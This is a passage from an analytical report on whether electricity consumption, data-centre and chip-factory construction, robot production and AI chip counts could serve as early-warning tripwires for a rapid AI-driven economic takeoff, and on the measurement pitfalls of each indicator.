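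Some power never passes through a utility's meter. Because grid connections are slow, many US developers plan to burn natural gas on site, and the IEA thinks on-site gas plants with 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity may power data centres by 2030. Operators need spare generators for reliability, so the IEA calculates that they must build 30–70% more capacity than they use. On that basis, on-site gas could supply very roughly 80 to 180 TWh a year if the computers ran constantly. In the IEA's central projection, world data-centre consumption rises by 465 TWh between 2025 and 2030, so a substantial part of the increase could be missing from utility records. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these gas projects have begun clearing land or building, so many may never be finished.

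Shortages can also hide growing demand. A company that wants ten times as much power but can obtain only 20% more will use 20% more, and the indicator will flatten. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an insurance broker's finding that data-centre demand is growing by 19% a year and the grid by 2%. Gas turbines, transformers and memory chips are also scarce, and the IEA says these bottlenecks make its more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. A flat reading would be partly accurate, because a lack of power would slow a takeoff that depended on new chips and factories. But it would be falsely reassuring about software progress, which can continue without new power plants.

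### Queues and forecasts

Requests to connect to the grid should in principle measure demand even when supply is short, and they arrive years before the electricity is used. But a request commits a developer to very little. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 gigawatts of US requests, about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity, according to Techstrong.it.

Many of these requests duplicate one another. The energy economist Severin Borenstein says developers routinely file for the same project with several utilities, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Flexential, a data-centre operator, negotiates with several power providers at once to find out which can connect it first, according to Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue*. Even for genuine projects, operators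 tend to request a larger connection than they initially need, because they fill a building with computers gradually.

In Texas, the queue of requests for electricity has grown much faster than consumption. In early 2025 ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, predicted a peak load of 148 gigawatts in 2030. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by April 2026 ERCOT had a preliminary forecast of 368 gigawatts in 2032, mostly because of requests from large customers. The record load was still the 85.5 gigawatts of August 2023. A tripwire based on the forecast would have fired even though peak demand had not exceeded that record.

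Queues can shrink just as abruptly. Exelon, which owns utilities in the eastern United States, cut its data-centre queue by nearly 40% in July 2026 by removing speculative projects. In queue data, tighter rules would then look like a collapse in demand. Requests are more informative when developers have to put down money, and more so when someone tracks them to completion. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) covers a filing in which the US energy department argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service, shrinks or is cancelled. The department wanted to assign costs fairly, but the same records would be valuable for a warning system.

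Forecasters have been badly wrong about computing and electricity before. In 1999 the US coal industry predicted that computers and networks would be using half of the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.5% in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025). Amory Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, recalled that such claims had led investors to build hundreds of unneeded power plants, and argued in May 2025 that the same thing was happening again. He said that AI's efficiency was roughly quadrupling each year, that many of the hundreds of proposed data centres would never be built, and that a boom in a few places such as Northern Virginia had been misreported as a national trend. He expected data centres to account for 5–10% of the growth in world electricity demand up to 2030, and thought they could plausibly account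 for about a quarter of US growth.

Lovins's world estimate has held up so far. In 2025 data centres accounted for 70 TWh of the roughly 800 TWh growth in electricity use, or just under 9%. But their share of US growth was around half, which is twice what he considered plausible and at the bottom of the range in the forecasts he criticized. One year is too short to test a prediction about the rest of the decade, and a cold winter also affected the US total. But consumption at AI-focused sites rose by half even though efficiency improved at least as fast as Lovins said it would, so efficiency alone is no reason to expect the boom to fade.

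Projections have also been too low. Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025. Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* notes that this was already beyond the outer bounds of a projection published in 2023. Because errors have been this large in both directions, a threshold should depend on electricity that customers have actually used.

Even actual consumption should be compared with past growth. Data centres' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report on AI. Growth slowed after both surges as companies improved their software and hardware. Doubling in five years takes growth of about 15% a year, so the 17% recorded in 2025 is only slightly faster than growth in those two periods,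 neither of which is considered a takeoff.

### How well physical measures have tracked growth

Economists have long used physical quantities to check official output figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of China's Liaoning province, told the US ambassador that local GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending instead. *The Economist* later combined the three into a "Li Keqiang index".

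The index became hard to interpret in 2015, when China's official GDP grew by 6.9% but electricity consumption rose by only about 0.5% and rail freight fell by more than a tenth. Some analysts concluded that the government was hiding a slump. Others pointed out that China was shifting from steel and cement towards services, which need less electricity and rail freight. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), used satellite images of night-time lights to work out how much weight each indicator deserved, and found no sign that official figures overstated growth.

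Night lights have a better record over long periods. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (2012), compared lights with GDP in 188 countries between 1992 and 2008. When a country's lights grew by 1% more than usual, its GDP typically grew by about 0.3% more. The relationship was noisy in any one country, so they recommended combining lights with official GDP figures. Lights added little in countries with good statistics, but in countries with poor statistics, the best estimate of growth gave roughly equal weight to the official figure and the one predicted from lights.

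These results support using physical indicators to check accounts that might be wrong or falsified. They give less support for using them to detect a takeoff, because a proxy works only while its relationship to output stays roughly the same. For example, US electricity demand grew by less than 0.7% a year in the decade to 2024, while real GDP grew by about 2.5% a year. A takeoff would probably change the mix of output far more than China's move into services did. Night-time lights would be a particularly poor guide to automated production, since a factory without workers can operate in the dark.

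### The most useful version

The most useful electricity indicator would be the monthly consumption of large computing sites, including power generated on site. Utilities already read these customers' meters, so a regulator could have the figures within weeks if the law required it. The 50-megawatt threshold in the PJM register would be a practical place to start. Developers could evade it by dividing a large site among several smaller connections, so the rule should count buildings that share power and cooling as one site. 商傳媒 reports that the EIA's proposed survey would do this.

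A regulator should convert the readings into a doubling time. At 2025 growth rates, consumption doubles in about 4.4 years for all data centres and in 1.7 years for AI-focused ones. AI-focused data centres would therefore already have crossed a two-year threshold, during an investment boom. A doubling time that kept shortening would be new, especially if it did so across several regions at once. Shortages could prevent the doubling time from shortening, so the regulator should also publish how much power developers have paid deposits for but can't yet obtain.

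National and world totals are still worth watching for a takeoff driven by robots and factories, whose electricity use would be spread across millions of ordinary industrial customers. The totals would dilute this signal much less, because industry uses far more electricity than data centres do. If businesses that use a tenth of the world's electricity doubled their consumption in a year, growth in world electricity use would rise by almost ten percentage points, about seven times the change in the growth rate between 2024 and 2025.

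## Tracking the construction of chip factories, data centres and robots

Construction records can give earlier notice than electricity meters, because a company has to put up a building before it can run machines in it. The notice is longest for chip factories, which take years to reach full output, and shortest for robot factories in China, which can open within a year. But a takeoff that began in software could be well under way before any construction began in response.

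### From a building site to finished chips

A chip factory, or fab, makes circuits on silicon discs called wafers. C.C. Wei heads TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. According to the industry site SemiWiki, he said in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". Full output therefore comes three to five years after construction starts.

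In January the news site Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's first fab in Arizona had been in commercial production since late 2024, that construction of the third had begun, and that the company was applying for a permit for a fourth. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October investor call, states that the company was installing equipment in the second fab and had brought that fab's production date forward to the third quarter of 2027.

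Each stage leaves different records. The US Census Bureau publishes construction spending every month, and the trade association SEMI forecasts chip factory openings and equipment spending. The Dutch company ASML reports its sales every quarter. It makes the most advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers.

| Stage | Typical duration | Records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
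| Plan and permit | Varies | Company budgets, permit applications | Companies can easily drop plans |
| Building | 2–3 years | Construction spending, satellite images, SEMI forecasts | A finished shell may stand empty |
| Tool installation | Part of the next 1–2 years | Lithography sales, equipment spending | Some tools go to existing fabs |
| Rise to full output | The rest of those 1–2 years | Company revenue, wafer output | Comes too late for early warning |

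Tool deliveries are the most convincing sign that a fab will open, since few companies would pay well over $100 million for an advanced lithography machine and leave it idle. Company budgets change before the tools arrive. TSMC invested about $40 billion in 2025 and planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026. It raised the plan to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported. Spending was set to rise by about half in a year. But the software company VectorShift's summary of the July investor call attributes part of the increase to higher tool prices, so the number of tools must have risen by less than the budget. A regulator would do better to collect counts of tools and monthly wafer capacity.

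The chip industry is also strongly cyclical. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 and by about 8% in 2023. Companies cut investment in such slumps and raise it again afterwards, so a tripwire based on one year's growth in investment could fire during an ordinary recovery. Comparing investment with its previous peak would avoid that.

A construction tripwire should use worldwide totals, because governments influence where companies build. US spending on electronics factories rose severalfold after Congress approved large chip subsidies in 2022. In January, Focus Taiwan cited a *New York Times* report that TSMC would commit to at least five more US chip factories as part of talks about lower tariffs on Taiwan. A factory built in Arizona instead of Taiwan because of a tariff adds to US construction without adding to world chip output.

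A count of new fabs can also miss growth. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was converting equipment from an older process generation to a newer one, shifting capacity between generations, and closing two old fabs to reuse their space. Each new generation also gets more from a wafer:

computing capacity made per year = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

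TSMC's next major generation of chip technology, due in 2028, should fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area and run 10–15% faster at the same power. On paper, each wafer would then provide about a third more computing capacity, without any new factories being built.

### What satellites and permits show about data centres

Data centres take less time to build than chip factories. Construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion will probably take four to five years.

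Public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, but satellite images provide an independent check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers use free, low-resolution images to see when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but postpones that date if the cooling or power equipment has not yet appeared.

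Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw:

computing power capacity = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Larger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling.

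Permits can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. Developers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size and often includes blueprints. But plans change, and the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than they use at their peak.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's database listed 96 AI data centres with 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing. Epoch AI estimated in December that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Coverage was about 15% when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database in late 2025. The rise in coverage would have roughly tripled the database's total even if nobody had built anything. A tripwire needs to follow a fixed set of sites or correct for changes in coverage.

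Announcements are a much worse guide to what will be built than visible construction. Nearly 600 projects with over 30 gigawatts of capacity were once due to open in 2026, but the satellite-data company SynMax later thought that about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts were likely (*Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027*). SynMax's images suggested widespread delays at US sites due in 2026, though the companies involved denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Developers also change plans after work begins. For example, OpenAI pulled out of an expansion in Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

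Even forecasts based on satellite images can be too optimistic. In May, Quartz (2026) reported Epoch AI's forecast that five data centres would reach a gigawatt that year. By November, Epoch AI's estimates implied that only two or three had, counting the power for cooling as well as computing. A threshold should therefore apply only to buildings with cooling equipment in place. Waiting for that equipment shortens the warning by several months but excludes most of the projects that will never open.

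Company accounts provide another measure. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing capacity costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Construction statistics therefore miss the servers and networks, which are about two thirds of the cost. Company accounts include them, but the totals also rise when chips become more expensive.

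Measuring capacity avoids both problems. The IEA's satellite tracking found that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, a doubling time of less than a year. This would already have triggered a tripwire set at a one-year doubling time, so here too the tripwire would have to be based on a further shortening.

### Early for demand, late for software

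According to SemiWiki's transcript of TSMC's January investor call, the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance. A fab that opens in 2027 therefore reflects what TSMC and its customers expected several years earlier. If they overestimated demand, the fab still opens but stands partly idle. Construction is an early signal of expected demand. Investors' expectations are useful, but they are not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

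*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers the time lags in each feedback loop that could drive a takeoff. If AI systems began to accelerate software research sharply in January 2028, and companies broke ground on new buildings at the same time, typical data centres would open in the first half of 2029 and new fabs would reach full output between 2031 and 2033. The takeoff could proceed without those fabs because better software can run on existing chips. If it lasted three years, it would be over before they made much difference.

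Budgets and permit applications would change sooner than buildings, perhaps within months. But companies would first have to recognize what was happening, and one that wanted to keep a breakthrough secret might avoid conspicuous changes to its plans.

Construction records are more reliable for ruling out a sudden surge in hardware than for predicting one. If no more fabs than usual are under construction, chip output is unlikely to grow tenfold in the next two years, even allowing for converted equipment and better processes. A government could then concentrate on signs of software progress inside AI companies. Construction records are less reassuring about robots, because robot factories take much less time to build.

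### Machines that build machines

Trammell's formula for the growth of a robot economy, s × A, also has a version that allows for wear. As before, each machine can build A new ones a year, and a share s of output goes into building them. If there are K machines and a fraction d of them wears out each year, then:

next year's stock = K + sAK − dK

growth rate = sA − d

Suppose a million robots could each build 1.5 robots a year (A = 1.5). If 40% of their output went into new robots, they would build 600,000 in a year. If 10% of the original stock, or 100,000 robots, wore out, the total would grow by 50% to 1.5 million. At that rate, the stock would double every 1.7 years. Raising A to 3 would increase growth to 110% and cut the doubling time to about 11 months. If A stayed at 1.5 but only 5% of output went into new robots, the stock would shrink.

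A has to cover the whole supply chain. A robot arm may help assemble thousands of other arms in a year, but its A is far lower, because other machines or people have to mine the metal, make the motors and build the factory. A takeoff would begin as machines replaced the people in this chain. Once everything was automated, growth would be fast but at a steady rate unless A or s kept rising.

Nobody can measure A or s directly, but both affect how fast the stock of robots grows. The two quantities to track are therefore the doubling time of working robots and the doubling time of the factory capacity that produces them. If factories make the same number of robots each year, that number becomes a smaller percentage of the stock, and growth slows. The stock can keep doubling at a steady pace only if factory capacity doubles at the same pace. Factory capacity is also the earlier signal, because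 new plants have to open before the additional robots can be built.

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that companies installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The working stock rose by 9% to 5 million, and at that rate it doubles in about eight years. Installations were about 13% of the stock at the start of the year, so the formula implies that roughly 4% of the stock retired. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, an average rise of about 7% a year after 2026, which shows no sign of a takeoff.

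Other robots are multiplying faster. Epoch AI estimated output and growth for several types:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

A tripwire set at a one-year doubling time would already have been triggered by humanoid robots, although most of them can't do much useful work and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. In May the International Federation of Robotics said that factories and households would not adopt humanoids on a mass scale in the near or medium term. Also requiring a minimum stock, or better still a minimum share of industrial work, would prevent such false alarms.

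National robot figures need the same caution as national fab counts. Installations rose by 20% in China, which now accounts for 59% of the world total, but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. The federation expects trade and industrial policies to move factories between countries without ending the worldwide trend.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

In the most detailed published estimate, Damon Binder's in AI Frontiers, the economy doubles every year if it reinvests as much as possible. Binder calculated this from 2017 input-output tables covering 402 industries. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. With full reinvestment but no fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

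Binder assumes no new technology, which makes the estimate conservative, but he also leaves out the rising cost of extracting raw materials, which he argues matters little because mining is only about 1% of output. Input-output tables have a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. This record is weaker support for a forecast about an automated economy, which would buy a very different mix of goods.

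One objection is that some tasks will still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone displaced from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This argument works less well if the remaining task requires a rare skill rather than one that most people can learn quickly.

Regulation and slow adoption are a more serious obstacle. Trammell finds it entirely plausible that they could slow things down a lot for two or three decades, especially if countries coordinated. Binder thinks such restraint would fail, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, gives annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Trammell and Binder disagree mainly about whether governments could keep to an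 agreement, which can't be determined from input-output tables.

At the other extreme, Trammell supports his octopus comparison with Davidson and Hadshar's argument that superintelligent robots could probably multiply about that fast before natural resources ran short. That argument concerns physical limits, so it is little help in setting a threshold for the first years of a takeoff.

Growth in those first years would be slower than any of the headline figures, because the automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's simulations, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot output rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Factory employment might even rise at first, as companies hired people to build the machines, so a tripwire based on industrial job losses could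 be triggered late.

Epoch AI separately estimated how many humanoid robots could be made each year if demand surged suddenly at the end of 2027 and people still managed production. It considers 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. Building the factories would take six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, although Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. These conversions would be easy to miss in construction statistics, so the indicator should count production lines as well as new buildings.

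Parts suppliers might provide an earlier sign. Humanoids need precision gearboxes called reducers at their main joints, and the world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025, so production can grow a great deal before it reaches the limit. Making millions of humanoids a year would first require new reducer capacity, and a regulator could ask reducer manufacturers how much they were adding.

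## Counting the world's AI chips

Factories under construction show how many AI chips the world may be able to make in a few years, while the number already sold shows roughly how much AI it can run now. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the total sold at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most popular AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI updates its estimates often enough for a tripwire to use them, but the growth rate depends heavily on the period, quantity and unit researchers choose.

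### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from what customers pay. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split that revenue among chip models, then divides each part by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue from a model ÷ average price

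H100-equivalents = chips sold × (peak speed of that model ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Peak speed here means the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform in a second. These operations use short, imprecise numbers, which are accurate enough for much AI work. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $12.8 billion of its B200 chips in the third quarter of 2025 at $37,000 each, or 347,000 chips. A B200 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, so these chips add 877,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 750,000 to 1.02 million.

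Epoch AI uses different methods for other companies. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts, and the price per chip from the cost of the components plus Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's chips and on analysts' estimates for Huawei's. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

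Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation outside China. These figures are a useful check on the revenue method, which had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, according to Epoch AI.

Most of the published ranges are wider than those errors. They typically extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If the estimated world total were off by that much and the actual total doubled every nine months, a tripwire set at a fixed number of chips would fire about five months early or late. A constant percentage error does not affect the measured growth rate, which is a good reason to prefer thresholds on growth.

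The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for other makers. Epoch AI thinks the other makers' later start hardly affects the growth rate, because they made less than a tenth of the total in early 2024. The count leaves out gaming processors and chips for self-driving cars.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. By May the estimate was 20 million. Both figures describe 2025, and the earlier one included Nvidia's sales only up to late October, so the difference doesn't measure growth between January and May.

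About 4 million of the 20 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Extrapolating from there at Epoch AI's latest estimated growth rate for quarterly sales gives a total of close to 40 million by the end of September 2026.

### Seven months or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In October, Epoch AI put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. A yearly growth factor converts to a doubling time as follows:

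doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

This gives seven months for the January estimate and nine for the October one. A tripwire set at eight months (2.8-fold growth) would have fired in January but not in October.

Sales growth didn't have to slow between those two dates for the answer to change. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the October estimate starts after that surge. Suppose that the world bought one unit of computing capacity in 2022, six times as much in 2023, and 2.5 times as much in each year as in the year before from then on:

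| Year | Capacity sold | Growth in sales | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2023 | 6 | 6-fold | 7 | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |

From 2022 to 2025, sales grew 37.5-fold, an average of 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Without the surge of 2023, they grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Both figures are correct, but the first includes a surge that had been over for two years by 2025. A longer window gives a third figure. Epoch AI found that the total for Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months.

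The estimates are also statistically uncertain. The January estimate had a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months, so the threshold lay at the edge of that range. In October Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant. They might also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips.

The table also shows that the total grows faster than sales for several years after a surge. Something similar happened in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing capacity tripled and the amount added was 2.7 times what it had been in 2024. That is a doubling time of 7.6 months for the stock and 8.4 months for sales. A legal tripwire set at a doubling time below eight months would therefore have been triggered if it was based on the stock, but not if it was based on sales.

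New products can make a single quarter's growth look like a takeoff. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the average chip was about a fifth more powerful, so the computing capacity shipped doubled. Comparing the latest four quarters with the previous four would smooth out much of this jump.

A law would have to specify the quantity measured, the time window and the companies covered, and require the agency to recalculate earlier periods whenever its method changed. The test could then be whether growth over the past year was faster than over the year before. Epoch AI's figures would not have met this test in January or October, because growth had slowed considerably since 2023.

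### One unit for different jobs

H100-equivalents measure peak speed at arithmetic. But a chip that runs AI models for users also needs enough memory and has to exchange data quickly with the chips around it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, yet Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent.

This choice of unit can hide much of the growth. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Those rates mean doubling in 5.5 and 8.7 months, so an eight-month tripwire would again fire only on the first. Li's index of agent capacity is more realistic because it accounts for memory and communication between chips, but it depends on assumptions about what people use the chips for, and these will change as AI does. It would be sensible to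 publish both series and set any threshold in 8-bit operations, the simpler unit, which companies would find harder to dispute.

Specifications can also exaggerate what a chip does in practice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, but that ranking is based on rated speed, which may not match real performance.

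### Chips sold, installed and running

Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, so its total includes some that are not yet running. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be in operation. If it took two quarters, only 12 million would be.

The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale to a server manufacturer before any data centre receives the chips.

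A constant delay between sale and use wouldn't affect the growth rate much, but the delay could easily change. If data centres ran short of power, chips would pile up in warehouses, and the count of sales would keep rising while the amount of AI in operation stalled. Conversely, shortening the delay from two quarters to one at the end of 2025 would have raised working capacity by a third, from 12 to 16 million, with no extra sales. Electricity readings from large computing sites would help distinguish these cases, since a chip in a warehouse draws no power.

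Even an installed chip may be idle some of the time. When Epoch AI estimates how much computing a company "uses", it means the capacity available to that company, not the hours the chips run.

### The share held by leading AI companies

Most AI chips don't belong to the companies that develop the most advanced models, and those companies probably don't use most of them either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether they owned it or rented it:

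| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the world's working capacity if installation takes three months. The rest went to smaller AI developers, cloud customers, and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

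OpenAI's figure is among the better ones because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases resemble Nvidia's overall sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares the result with an estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 and 1.64 million, but differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second. The evidence on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is weaker because it rests largely on a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors.

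The leading companies' share matters because the software loop depends on the computing available to them, and they can expand by taking capacity from everyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, but a count of the world total would not reveal the shift. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so the shift towards them has probably continued.

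Figures for a single company can mislead in the other direction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. That equals about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, but the deal added no chips to the world. A tripwire should use the combined capacity of the leading developers, because transfers among them then cancel out. Its rules would also have to specify whether a model running on a partner's computers counts as the developer's use, which can change a company's total by 10–25%.

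Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A regulator could replace much of the guesswork with quarterly reports from these five and a few specialist cloud companies, listing their installed chips and largest customers. To separate research from other uses, it would also need records from the AI developers.

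### Smuggling and rented chips

National counts are much less reliable than the world total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. But US export controls ban the sale of many advanced chips to China, so smugglers have reason to keep their shipments out of the records.

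Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing by the end of 2025, then adjusts for false allegations, shipments that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each probably sells. The median estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

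Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how many diverted chips go undetected. Epoch AI's model uses the assumption that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of them, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based the central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable.

Chip smuggling hardly matters for a worldwide tripwire, because smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world total and most are already in the count, since Nvidia recorded a sale before a middleman diverted them. It matters a great deal for a tripwire based on China's capacity. The central estimate of smuggled chips is about a third of China's total, and at the top of the range smugglers would have supplied most of that total. Charts from the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for China's computing clusters as a lower bound.

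Renting creates a larger gap between where chips are and who benefits from them. A company in one country can use a data centre in another, and the chips will appear in customs records under the data centre's country. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally permitted when the estimate was published in April 2026. A national count is therefore weak evidence of which country's companies could be approaching a takeoff. Contracts between cloud companies and their customers would be a better source if the regulator could trace shell companies to their owners.

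### Old chips and better software

Epoch AI assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years, but it doesn't subtract old ones from its total. This makes little difference at present, because if the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only 1/27 of it, or about 4%.

Retirement would matter more if growth slowed. If sales stayed constant and every chip lasted five years, the number of working chips would level off after five years, but a running total of chips sold would keep rising. Because that total can never fall, it would be useless for deciding when to end an emergency measure. Cloud companies could solve this by reporting how many chips they have in service, including old ones moved to less demanding work.

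The count also leaves out improvements in software, which is a much bigger omission. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper and faster chips explain some of that drop, but the stock of hardware grows far too slowly to explain most of it.

### Which takeoffs the count would catch

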